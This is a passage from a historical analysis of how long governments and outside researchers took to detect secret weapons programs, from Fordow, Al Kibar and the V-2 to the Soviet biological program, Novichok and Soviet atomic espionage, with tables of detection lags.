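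This was a sensible reading of the pictures, but it now looks wrong about the tunnels. In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. It contained a photograph of the plant's support buildings, taken in 2004 or earlier, from a project to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. *Iran’s Nuclear Archive reveals Fordow was built originally to make weapon-grade uranium* (2019), published by the FDD, a Washington think tank, concludes that construction began as early as 2002, which pictures of the tunnel entrances could not have established.

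American officials have never said exactly when they learned of Fordow, only that by September 2009 they had known of it for several years. The earliest briefing with a known date is the one Barack Obama received as president-elect, between November 2008 and January 2009. Counting to that briefing, the lag was six to seven years from the first tunnelling, or 17 months to three years from the later construction. The true lag could be shorter, since President Bush may well have heard earlier. Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow in December 2011, so the capability lag was about minus three years, or more negative if Bush knew earlier.

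Officials gave two slightly different explanations for their long silence. One told reporters that information had pointed to a secret centrifuge plant "from the very beginning", but that early construction "could have multiple uses" and would not have convinced other countries. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* dates high confidence in the plant's purpose only to 2009. Both could be true if a human source revealed the purpose early and pictures supported it only later. But officials had reason to make their intelligence sound good, and without the documents it is hard to tell how much they knew in earlier years such as 2007.

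Fordow became public on 25 September 2009. Iran had learned that the site was no longer secret and sent the IAEA a vague letter that week. The United States, Britain and France then gave the agency a detailed briefing, on the 24th according to the White House or the 23rd according to the American talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*.

### Al Kibar

Syria built a reactor with North Korean help at Al Kibar, in a desert canyon near the Euphrates. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American agencies collected evidence about the project for roughly six years before they understood it.

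Construction probably began in 2001. That year the agencies obtained information about dealings between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians. They then reviewed older reports and saw that the contacts had probably started by 1997. By 2003 analysts judged from the people involved that the dealings were probably nuclear, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in eastern Syria. They searched satellite pictures of the region and, in 2005 or 2006, found a large building they could not identify. The only good older picture showed much the same building, already complete on the outside.

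Syria disguised its reactor at Al Kibar. The building had no power lines, whereas Dimona's had looked too big for a research reactor. It had no obvious cooling system because pipes carried river water to an underground tank. After finishing the main hall, the Syrians added thin outer walls and a light false roof. These hid how closely the building's outline resembled that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, which American analysts knew well.

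In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building, over a long period. They showed the steel liner of a reactor vessel and an array of tubes for fuel and control rods like the one at Yongbyon. Analysts established that this was the same building as in the satellite pictures by matching its windows, doors and ducts. Officials would not say where the photographs came from, but later press accounts said Israeli agents had copied them from a Syrian official's computer.

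After that, analysts were highly confident that the building held a reactor. They had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping at the site, and low confidence that the plutonium was for weapons, because they had found no plant to separate it and no work on a bomb. They still told President Bush that they believed it was for weapons, since they could think of no other use for it.

Syria's purchases had also left evidence. Baker cites an IAEA finding that the country's atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, between 2002 and 2006. Syria later said the barite was for shielding hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as filtering acid. It is unclear whether any government noticed the purchases at the time.

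The program lag was 5 to 6.5 years, nearly all of it processing lag. Analysts recognised the reactor only shortly before it could have started operating. The Syrians finished the visible work in early August 2007, and Israel destroyed the building on 6 September. Official public confirmation came only on 24 April 2008, in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) and the accompanying briefing.

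### Yongbyon and Iraq

On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials showed three visitors from Stanford University a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. One of the visitors was Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. He had expected a few small groups of centrifuges, but his hosts told him there were 2,000. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) estimated that each year the plant could make up to two tonnes of reactor fuel or, if the North Koreans rearranged it, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

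Hecker's hosts said that work had begun in April 2009 and finished a few days before his visit. He had been in the same building in February 2008, when it housed a workshop for reactor fuel rods. The North Koreans had since rebuilt the interior. They had also expelled foreign inspectors and an American technical team in April 2009, so no outsiders were there to notice the work. Hecker wrote that the plant had gone undetected in the middle of a complex that foreign analysts studied closely.

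Satellite images did show construction that was visible from above at the same complex. North Korea began building a small new reactor there on 31 July 2010, and outside analysts identified the site from these images less than four months later, before the visitors saw its foundations.

North Korea had not hidden that it was enriching uranium, but outsiders did not know the plant's location or size. In April 2009 it declared that it would build its own light-water reactor and make the fuel, which has to be enriched. That September it told the United Nations that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. In an article for the American Physical Society, Hecker wrote that he had long believed the program existed but that the plant stunned him.

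The lag for the plant was about 19 months, from April 2009 to Hecker's visit or his published report of 20 November 2010. The processing lag was 14 to 19 months, depending on which North Korean statement counts as the first signal. If the plant was running, as his hosts insisted, the capability lag was only days. These figures assume that American intelligence had not secretly found the plant earlier, and no public document shows that it had.

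The program behind the plant was much older, and Hecker thought it might date from the 1970s or 1980s. He noted that Iran had needed about 20 years to get this many centrifuges working, and he worried that North Korea had another plant of equal or greater size elsewhere. If it did, the detection lag for that plant was already longer than for the hall he saw, and had no known upper limit.

Iraq kept a large enrichment effort secret for even longer. According to the history that international inspectors compiled after the Gulf War, Iraq began working on separating uranium with giant electromagnets in 1982. Foreign governments recognised the effort in June 1991, about nine years later.

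### How inspectors learned of undeclared sites

The IAEA has rarely found a secret plant by itself. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. Iraq was the exception, because the Security Council had given inspectors extraordinary powers there after the war. Baker found no state where the agency's ordinary procedures were the main reason for an investigation. Iran reported its Fordow plant to the agency itself, but reportedly only after learning that Western intelligence knew about it.

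Four states is a small sample, and nearly all the evidence comes from countries that had not accepted the stronger inspection powers available since the late 1990s. But a plausible reason for the result is that the IAEA's standard agreements centre on declared facilities, where inspectors count and measure the nuclear material. Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity from such a facility. Inspectors in North Korea also discovered from early checks that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Inspectors can use such measurements to show that a declaration is false, but not to find undeclared sites.

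Inspectors therefore have to wait for intelligence agencies to find a site and then to share what they know. The United States gave inspectors the coordinates of Natanz after about six months of growing suspicion. It watched Fordow for several years before briefing the IAEA, and it shared the evidence on Al Kibar only after the reactor had been destroyed.

### The V-2

After a German told them about rocket research, the British took more than three years to recognise the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The German army had funded rocket research since the early 1930s and drew up the requirements for the V-2 in 1936. In November 1939 Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German physicist, secretly sent the British legation in Oslo several pages on German weapons, which mentioned work on large rockets and a test site at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. R. V. Jones, the physicist in charge of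 scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, thought the Oslo report was genuine. Others in Whitehall suspected the Germans had planted it, partly because its author seemed to know too much about too many subjects.

Nobody followed up on the German rocket at first. A British pilot photographed Peenemünde almost by chance in May 1942, and photo interpreters noted large circular earthworks they could not explain. The V-2 made its first successful flight there on 3 October 1942. New reports from agents began to arrive that winter, and in March 1943 hidden microphones picked up two captured German generals talking about rockets. The chiefs of staff alerted Churchill in April, and Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, took over the investigation. In May he reported that the Germans seemed to be developing a heavy long-range rocket.

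More flights followed. On 18 June Jones noticed a pale, finned cylinder on a railway wagon in a photograph taken six days earlier. Pictures taken on 23 June showed rockets clearly.

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, still did not believe it. British rockets burned solid fuel, and he calculated that a solid-fuel rocket able to reach London would be absurdly heavy. He suggested that the objects were dummies, perhaps meant to distract from a pilotless aircraft. Jones replied that a hoax at Peenemünde made no sense, because it would invite bombing of one of Germany's most important research stations. On 29 June the War Cabinet's Defence Committee sided with Jones, and the raid on Peenemünde followed in August.

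Cherwell was right that many of the estimates he saw were impossible. Some British experts imagined a rocket of 60 tons or more, while the real one weighed about 13 tons. He was also right that the Germans had a pilotless aircraft, the V-1. But he wrongly assumed that German engineers faced the same limits as British ones, although the Germans had switched to liquid fuel.

Jones tells most of this story in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978), which presents him favorably, but the dates support his main point. If recognition came between Sandys's report of 17 May and the meeting of 29 June 1943, the processing lag from the Oslo report was about three and a half years. The program lag was about seven years from the 1936 requirements, or more than ten from the army's first rocket work. The capability lag was seven to nine months.

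### The missiles in Cuba

Soviet leaders approved the plan to put nuclear missiles in Cuba on 24 May 1962, and the first arrived by ship on 8 September. Crews kept them below deck at sea and moved them at night. President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October, 145 days after the decision and 38 days after the first delivery.

American U-2 spy planes had been watching the island, and on 29 August one photographed new anti-aircraft missile sites. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected that the Soviet Union had installed such expensive defences to protect something more important, such as missiles that could reach the United States. He kept making this argument in cables from his honeymoon in France. But on 19 September, 11 days after the first of these longer-range missiles reached Cuba, his own analysts argued in a formal estimate that Moscow had never put such missiles on foreign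 soil and would probably not take the risk now.

By then U-2s had stopped flying over the interior of western Cuba, where they were needed. None crossed it for more than five weeks after 5 September. One U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August, and China had shot down another, flown by a Taiwanese pilot, on 9 September. The next day senior officials in Washington, worried that Cuba's new defences might shoot one down, limited flights to the coast and quick dashes inland. Cloud prevented some of those flights.

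Reports from people on the ground eventually led officials to resume the flights. On 12 September a source in Havana saw a convoy carrying very long objects, and Washington had the report by 21 September. Analysts were wary because refugees had been reporting missiles in Cuba since before any arrived. But several later reports pointed to one area near San Cristóbal, in the west. Officials approved a flight over it on 9 October, waited for the weather to clear and sent the plane on 14 October. Analysts identified medium-range missiles in the photographs the next day. They could compare the images with pictures from Moscow parades and with technical manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West. Richard Lehman reconstructed much of this sequence for the CIA that November.

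The processing lag was 25 days, counting from the convoy report. Regular flights would have shortened the overall 38-day delay but probably not eliminated it, because little would have been visible at the launch sites until crews had worked there for a week or two.

### The Chinese silo fields

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute in California, found about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. He found them in commercial satellite images, and the Washington Post published the discovery on 30 June. Construction had begun around March 2020, about 15 months earlier.

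Inflatable domes over the holes hid the work inside, but they also made the field easier to recognise. China had used similar domes at a missile training area that analysts already knew, and the domes at Yumen stood about three kilometres apart in a regular grid. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists searched for the same pattern elsewhere. On 26 July he and his colleague Hans Kristensen announced a second field, near Hami, where work had begun only that March and domes covered just 14 silos. A third field turned up in August.

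These lags measure how long it took the public to find out. After the Hami announcement, US Strategic Command remarked that the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along. The American government had probably recognised the fields earlier, but it has not said when. The Pentagon judged in its 2023 report on China's military that China had finished the fields in 2022 and had loaded at least some of the silos, so even outsiders found the fields before the silos held missiles.

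### Why some lags were so much longer

The table gives the lag from the start of work, or from the decision to deploy, for each case.

| Case | Start | First signal | Recognition | Public disclosure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | About December 2001 | By about June 2002 | August 2002 | 6 months to 2½ years | Arms Control Wonk |
| Fordow | 2002; main construction 2006–07 | "Several years" before September 2009 | By January 2009 | 25 September 2009 | At most 6 to 7 years; 17 months to 3 years from main construction | FDD; Brannan; White House |
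| Al Kibar | 2001 | 2001 or earlier | Spring 2007 | 24 April 2008 | 5 to 6½ years | U.S. government |
| Yongbyon hall | April 2009 | April or September 2009 | 12 to 20 November 2010 | 20 November 2010 | About 19 months | Hecker |
| Iraqi enrichment | 1982 | Not established | June 1991 | Mid-1991 | About 9 years | Post-war inspections |
| V-2 | 1936 | November 1939 | May to June 1943 | 1944 | About 7 years | Jones |
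| Missiles in Cuba | 24 May 1962 | 21 September 1962 | 16 October 1962 | 22 October 1962 | 145 days | Lehman; Soviet records |
| Yumen silos | About March 2020 | Not public | By 30 June 2021 | 30 June 2021 | At most 15 to 16 months | Eveleth and Lewis |
| Hami silos | About March 2021 | Not public | By 26 July 2021 | 26 July 2021 | At most 5 months | Korda and Kristensen |

Most of the delay in finding the Cuban missile sites came from not looking. Once a plane flew over the right place, finding them took no more than two days. The outsiders who found the Chinese silos could also have bought the satellite pictures a year earlier, and the only obstacle was the size of the desert they had to search. The British likewise failed to look between 1939 and 1942, when they might have followed up the Oslo report with a few flights over Peenemünde.

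Misunderstanding caused the later part of the V-2 delay, when the British had photographs of rockets but still argued about whether such rockets were possible. Misunderstanding and concealment are harder to separate at Al Kibar. Until 2005 the Americans knew of suspicious dealings but had no site to examine. For the next year or two they had the site but could not work out what it was, largely because the Syrians had disguised the one feature that analysts would have recognised. Concealment worked best at Yongbyon, where the North Koreans used an existing building, and in Iraq.

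The missile sites generally took less time to detect than the nuclear plants, probably in large part because they were more familiar. Analysts in 1962 knew what a Soviet missile looked like, and after the Yumen field was found, researchers knew what a Chinese silo field looked like. The V-2 took as long to detect as a hidden reactor because nobody outside Germany had seen anything like it. The table omits plants that nobody has found, so it makes detection look somewhat faster than it is.

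Governments that were slow to recognize a weapon or facility sometimes still did so before it was in use. Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar each took years to build, and American analysts identified all three before they operated. The V-2 had already flown when the British recognized it, but the Germans did not start firing it at London until almost two years after that first flight.

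## Programs revealed mainly by insiders: biological and chemical weapons, and the Manhattan Project

Western governments took about eight years to conclude that the Soviet Union was probably breaking the treaty against biological weapons, and about eighteen to learn from a defector how large its program was. Biological and chemical programs leave few traces that outsiders can interpret, so governments have depended on insiders, who may come forward late or never. But a well-placed insider can reveal a program almost at once. Soviet spies reported on the British atomic bomb project within weeks of Churchill's decision to go ahead.

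### Why these programs are hard to see

A biological weapons plant uses much the same equipment as a vaccine factory or a brewery, mainly fermenters, the tanks in which microbes multiply. Smithson (2025) notes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that such buildings have few outward features that a satellite could pick out. Programs can also be small, and Smithson estimates that Iraq's employed about 500 people. Even a large plant can look ordinary. At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, one Soviet building held ten fermenters, each four storeys high, and could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. Analysts could have recognised the site's bunkers from above, but nothing on the outside of the other buildings showed what they were for.

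Weapons tests are also hard to spot. The Soviet military tested germ weapons on animals in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. American analysts had aerial photographs from 1957 and German intelligence files that described the island as a germ weapons test site. In a 1965 report they still declined to call it one, partly because the grids on the ground were small and unlike those at American proving grounds. In 1986, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was calling the island only a "candidate" test site.

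Even inspectors inside a laboratory may be unable to prove that it is developing weapons. Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, inspected four Soviet laboratories with a British and American team in January 1991. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he described a steel chamber at Obolensk, south of Moscow, with heavy dents on the inside of its door. He was sure that explosions had made the dents during tests of how to spread germs through the air. His hosts said that workmen had made them with a hammer because the door fitted badly. The treaty allows research on defences against germ weapons, so an inspector who finds dangerous microbes also has to judge what they are for.

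Chemical weapons are similar in this respect. A factory that makes nerve agents, which kill by disrupting the signals between nerves and muscles, can pass for one that makes pesticides. The agents leave residues, but a foreign government usually has to collect a sample close to the plant to find them.

### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union first ordered work on germ weapons in a secret 1928 decree, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016). In February 1938 its defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, said in a speech that the country was "fully prepared" to use them against an enemy that used them first. Foreign governments therefore had some reason to think that the Soviet Union had such weapons. They later missed a much larger program that Soviet leaders began while negotiating a ban.

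The United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty Britain had proposed that forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons. It came into force in March 1975. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the Soviet leadership's approval of a "massive expansion" of the program to the end of 1971. Smithson also gives 1971, while Zilinskas prefers about 1972. The original documents are still secret, so the month is uncertain. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, had persuaded officials that the new techniques of genetic engineering could produce better weapons.

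In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo disguised the expansion by setting up and funding an organisation, later named Biopreparat, that looked like a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that it had 52 sites and that civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of them. He estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that the Defence Ministry's own germ-weapons laboratories employed another 15,000. Smithson also puts the total for the whole weapons effort at about 65,000, but she counts only about 30,000 of Biopreparat's staff as working on weapons.

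Although the program had many employees, few knew enough to reveal the secret. Zilinskas (2006) explains in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that every secret activity had a cover story, or "legend". If an outsider learned that a laboratory was studying a dangerous virus, officials would say that it was developing a vaccine. The cover story for the offensive program was itself a secret defensive program, Problem 5. A local official who became curious about an institute would hear that its work was defensive and therefore secret, which sounded reasonable.

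Scientists learned the program's purpose in stages. According to Smithson, most accepted what seemed to be ordinary research jobs. Those with higher clearance were told that they were helping to defend the country against an aggressive American program. Only those with a third level of clearance learned that the work was offensive, and even then most knew only about their own part of it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, watched the scientists constantly, and very few could travel abroad.

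American officials had accidentally supported the story about an American program. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After 1969 they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive program was continuing. The CIA found out in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg doubts that it affected the Soviet decision. He adds that Soviet agencies never found the supposed American program, which did not exist. They could conclude little from this, because a real program might have been just as hard to find.

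### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

An accident gave Western governments their best early evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979, workers at Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, took a clogged filter out of an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours without it and blew anthrax spores over the neighbourhood (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By the official Soviet count, 96 people fell ill and 66 died, but the true number is uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

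American agencies already had some evidence of the accident that spring. Satellite pictures and intercepted messages showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. But analysts looked for these signs only after rumours reached the West, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified documents (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported a germ accident. On 15 October the CIA circulated an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths at Sverdlovsk, but the agency treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation.

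The evidence became stronger over the winter. By 16 January 1980 the CIA considered the émigré accounts consistent with other intelligence. On 3 March the DIA wrote that the evidence "points strongly to an illegal store of biological agents". Insiders, or people close to them, mattered even in this case. Smithson reports that a March DIA assessment drew on four Soviet informants, the most important of them a physician who had talked to doctors treating the victims.

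In mid-March an interagency committee on foreign weapons formally concluded that there was a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active biological weapons program at the site, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The State Department dissented because, although it accepted that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks, it saw too little evidence that the facility was currently producing them.

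The committee was right about the main point, but American analysts made several mistakes. Some reports described an explosion, when the cause was a missing filter. Analysts also believed that inhaled anthrax killed within days, so when deaths continued for nearly two months, they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. But inhaled spores can take weeks to cause symptoms, as researchers had found in the 1950s and others later rediscovered.

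Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA asked to examine the evidence, was sceptical. The medical reports were mostly second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The Reagan administration had also accused the Soviet Union's allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and Meselson had helped show that the accusation lacked support. In 1988 he called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible", and he told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence favoured it.

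Meselson changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the compound, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Only an escape of spores from the laboratory could easily explain this pattern.

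Experts still disagreed about how much had escaped. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, Smithson gives about 100 grams, and the DIA had estimated up to 10 kilograms in 1986. The amount matters because the committee had argued in 1980 that the release was too large for peaceful research. If less than a gram escaped, that argument was weak, even though its conclusion was correct.

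### Pasechnik's defection

By the mid-1980s American officials were openly accusing the Soviet Union of running an offensive biological weapons program. In a public 1986 booklet, the DIA said that the Soviet effort was far too big to be defensive and that biotechnology was rapidly entering the weapons program. In other reports, American analysts named at least seven military sites and described the secret council that supervised the work. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, later said that these estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they went beyond the evidence too often.

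In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British intelligence verified his identity and flew him to England within hours.

Davis recalled that his heart sank when he read the first message about what Pasechnik had said, because it described a strategic program. Most Western analysts who suspected a Soviet program had argued over whether the weapons were for the battlefield or for attacks on whole populations. Pasechnik said the Soviet Union was preparing plague for attacks on populations. Over months of questioning, he described a huge network that had operated since the early 1970s. Britain quickly told the United States, and by April 1990 the leaders of both governments had heard enough to authorise a joint protest to Moscow.

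The public found out later. The Spectator (1993) was the first British publication to name Pasechnik, more than three years after he defected. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, had already confirmed to President Bush in February 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. He repeated this in public that spring.

Pasechnik's account left some questions open, and officials did not always believe the insiders who followed him. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992. One of the scientists who questioned him dismissed his account of engineered germs as "sheer fantasy". According to Smithson, American officials began to accept it only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the interviews. Intelligence officials did not debrief Serguei Popov, who had worked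 on some of the most advanced projects, until eight years after he reached the United States.

Some scepticism was justified. The CIA and the Pentagon decided that Alibek had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made or could make each year, although later visits to the factories revealed a very large capacity. Davis writes that intercontinental missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead.

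### The program lag and the processing lag

The Soviet case needs two recognition dates. In March 1980, American analysts formally recognised that one military laboratory probably had an illegal program. British and American leaders learned of the whole network between Pasechnik's arrival and April 1990.

| Lag | From | To | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program lag, to the first formal finding | End of 1971 | Mid-March 1980 | About 8 years | Leitenberg; State Department |
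| Program lag, to the whole network | End of 1971 | October 1989 to April 1990 | About 18 years | Leitenberg; Frontline |
| The same, from the founding of Biopreparat | 1973–74 | October 1989 to April 1990 | 15 to 17 years | Davis; Frontline |
| Processing lag, to the first formal finding | April or May 1979 | Mid-March 1980 | 10 to 11 months | Wampler and Blanton; State Department |
| Processing lag, to the whole network | April or May 1979 | October 1989 to April 1990 | 10½ to 11 years | Wampler and Blanton; Frontline |

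The processing lag of more than ten years is somewhat misleading, because for most of the 1980s analysts lacked evidence more than they misread it. Better reading of the files could have exposed the Dimona reactor a year or more earlier. In the Soviet case it could have saved some months in 1979, since the satellite pictures were already in the archive. But Compound 19 belonged to the Defence Ministry, not to Biopreparat, and nobody could have deduced 52 sites from an accident at one army laboratory.

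A capability lag is hard to define here because the Soviet Union had biological weapons long before it expanded the program. Leitenberg writes that even in 1990, Soviet stockpiles held only older strains that had not been genetically modified.

### Were governments blind?

Davis is less forgiving about the delay, which he blames on "nuclear blindness", a tunnel vision that made successive governments believe "it is only the size of the bang that matters". In his account, the American withdrawal in 1969 left the false impression that germ weapons did not work, and the treaty then made the problem seem solved. Governments moved or retired their experts, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. Even in 1979, after Sverdlovsk, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". Davis writes that it took technical experts until 1989 to 1991 to convince their own governments that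 the Soviet and Iraqi programs were real and important.

The record only partly supports this. The American committee concluded in March 1980, nine years before Pasechnik arrived, that the Soviet Union probably had an illegal program, and the Reagan administration accused Moscow throughout the decade. Davis himself told Frontline that by the mid-to-late 1980s the intelligence staff was "firmly of the opinion" that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret program, and that they knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail about the weapons. Frank Malinoski, an American army doctor who also joined the 1991 visits, agreed in Frontline's *Frank Malinoski* that intelligence agencies had long suspected a program and that the defector "added substance".

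Davis's two accounts are compatible if the analysts could see the program but their political leaders refused to. That fits Britain better than the United States, where senior officials were making the accusations themselves. The failure of the yellow rain accusation and scientific doubts about Sverdlovsk also gave people sensible reasons to hesitate that were unrelated to nuclear weapons.

His explanation, nuclear blindness, may account for why governments misjudged the program's purpose and underestimated it, but it does not explain why they could not prove that the program existed. In 1969 the CIA thought the Soviet military was sceptical about germ weapons and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. Smithson reports that British and American officials generally assumed a nuclear power would not bother with biological weapons, and that Pasechnik proved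 them wrong.

### Iraq's biological program

American and Israeli agencies recognised that Iraq had a biological program within several years of its restart in 1983, but they did not know where most of it was. The program, which Iraq said dated back to at least 1974, had been faltering by the late 1970s. Smithson writes that American and Israeli agencies began warning about it in the late 1980s and identified Salman Pak as a biological research site in 1989. The program lag to 1989 was five to seven years from the restart, or 14 to 16 years from 1974.

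The bombing campaign of early 1991 showed how much the Americans and their allies knew about Iraq's biological weapons program. They bombed Salman Pak and another genuine site, Al Taji. They also bombed Al Muthanna because it made chemical weapons, without realising that it had a role in the biological program. They missed Al Hakam, the main factory for biological agents, even though it stood alone in the desert behind heavy security and had a layout like Al Muthanna's. They wrongly identified two other plants as producers and destroyed a baby milk factory that had nothing to do with the program. They hit 19 storage bunkers, but none held the biological weapons, which Iraq had hidden at airfields, in a canal and in a railway tunnel.

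The CIA had correctly reported just before the war that Iraq had bombs filled with anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq had begun converting its weapons to carry germs only in November 1990, so the capability lag for filled weapons was at most about two months. But experts who saw the intelligence at the time told Smithson that it rested "more on probabilities than evidence", so the analysts may have been partly lucky.

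United Nations inspectors spent the next four years trying to prove that the program had existed. Iraq had destroyed its filled weapons in 1991 and converted Al Hakam to make animal feed and pesticide. One of the inspectors' best clues was that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients on which microbes feed, supposedly for hospitals that could not have used nearly so much. The inspectors forced Iraq to admit on 1 July 1995, about 12 years after it restarted the program, that it had made biological agents. The most important insider to talk was Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons effort, who did not defect until 7 August. Iraq then admitted that it had put the agents into weapons.

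An insider later misled Western governments about Iraq's biological weapons. In 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's program was active and larger than before the 1991 war. Their claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories relied on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no mobile laboratories and no active program. The agencies had made this mistake partly because they had underestimated Iraq's earlier program.

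### Nerve agents in Germany and the Soviet Union

The Allies discovered Germany's nerve agents only by capturing them. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, first made one of them, tabun, on 23 December 1936 while looking for new insecticides. He demonstrated it in 1937 to the German army, which adopted it as a weapon. A factory at Dyhernfurth, in what is now Poland, began producing it in 1942 and made about 12,000 tonnes.

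The British had a good source almost two years before the war ended. In May 1943 they captured a German chemist in Tunisia who had worked at the army's chemical weapons laboratory in Berlin. He described an agent unlike any gas the Allies knew, which made the pupils contract and could kill quickly. Intelligence officers wrote up his account that July, but British chemical weapons experts did not follow it up, according to Jonathan Tucker's history *War of Nerves* (2006). In April 1945 Allied troops captured unfamiliar German shells, and chemists tested the contents and realised what they were.

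The program lag was seven to eight years, from the army's decision in 1937 to April 1945, or more than eight from Schrader's discovery. The capability lag, counted from the start of production at Dyhernfurth, was nearly three years. The processing lag was 23 months from the prisoner's capture, or 21 from the written report.

The Germans made the opposite mistake. They took the absence of research on related chemicals from American journals, which had stopped publishing it, as a sign that the Allies had nerve agents too. In fact, the Americans were keeping work on insecticides secret. In May 1943 Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director, told Hitler that the Allies probably knew about these agents and could make more of them than Germany could. This false detection may have helped keep Germany from using tabun.

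The Soviet Union kept its Novichok nerve agents secret for longer. It began the program, code-named Foliant, around 1971, and chemists made the first agents within a few years. In September 1989 it agreed with the United States to exchange data on chemical weapons but did not disclose this research, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

In September 1992, Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the main research institute in Moscow, revealed the agents in a newspaper article he wrote with Lev Fedorov. His job had been to make sure that foreign spies could not detect the work from chemical traces outside the plants. He had found such traces himself, at levels that alarmed him, but foreign governments had nobody close enough to sample them.

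The lag from 1971 to Mirzayanov's article was about 21 years, but this measures public discovery. No released document shows when Western governments first recognised the program. They may have known before 1992, so 21 years is an upper limit on their lag.

### Soviet spies and the atomic bomb

The Soviet Union learned of the British and American bomb projects about three years before the first test. In April 1940, Britain set up a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to study whether a bomb was possible. Churchill approved a full project on 30 August 1941. On 25 September, 26 days later, the Soviet intelligence station in London cabled Moscow an account of an official meeting on the bomb. The source was probably John Cairncross, a civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union.

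Moscow was slow to act on its spies' reports. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, suspected that the British might be planting false information. His staff prepared a memorandum for Stalin in March 1942, but it may not have reached him until 6 October. Another clue came in April 1942, when a young physicist, Georgy Flerov, wrote to Stalin. Flerov had noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he guessed that the research had become secret because it was heading towards a weapon. He was right, although the same kind of evidence had misled the Germans about nerve agents.

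If recognition came between March and October 1942, the program lag was about two to two and a half years counted from the MAUD committee's first meeting, or six to thirteen months counted from Churchill's decision. The processing lag was roughly six months to a year. For the American project, which began with a small government committee in October 1939, the program lag was two and a half to three years. The first bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, so the capability lag was between minus 33 and minus 40 months. Stalin knew of the American project well before Harry Truman, who was first fully briefed on it in April 1945, after becoming president. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history.

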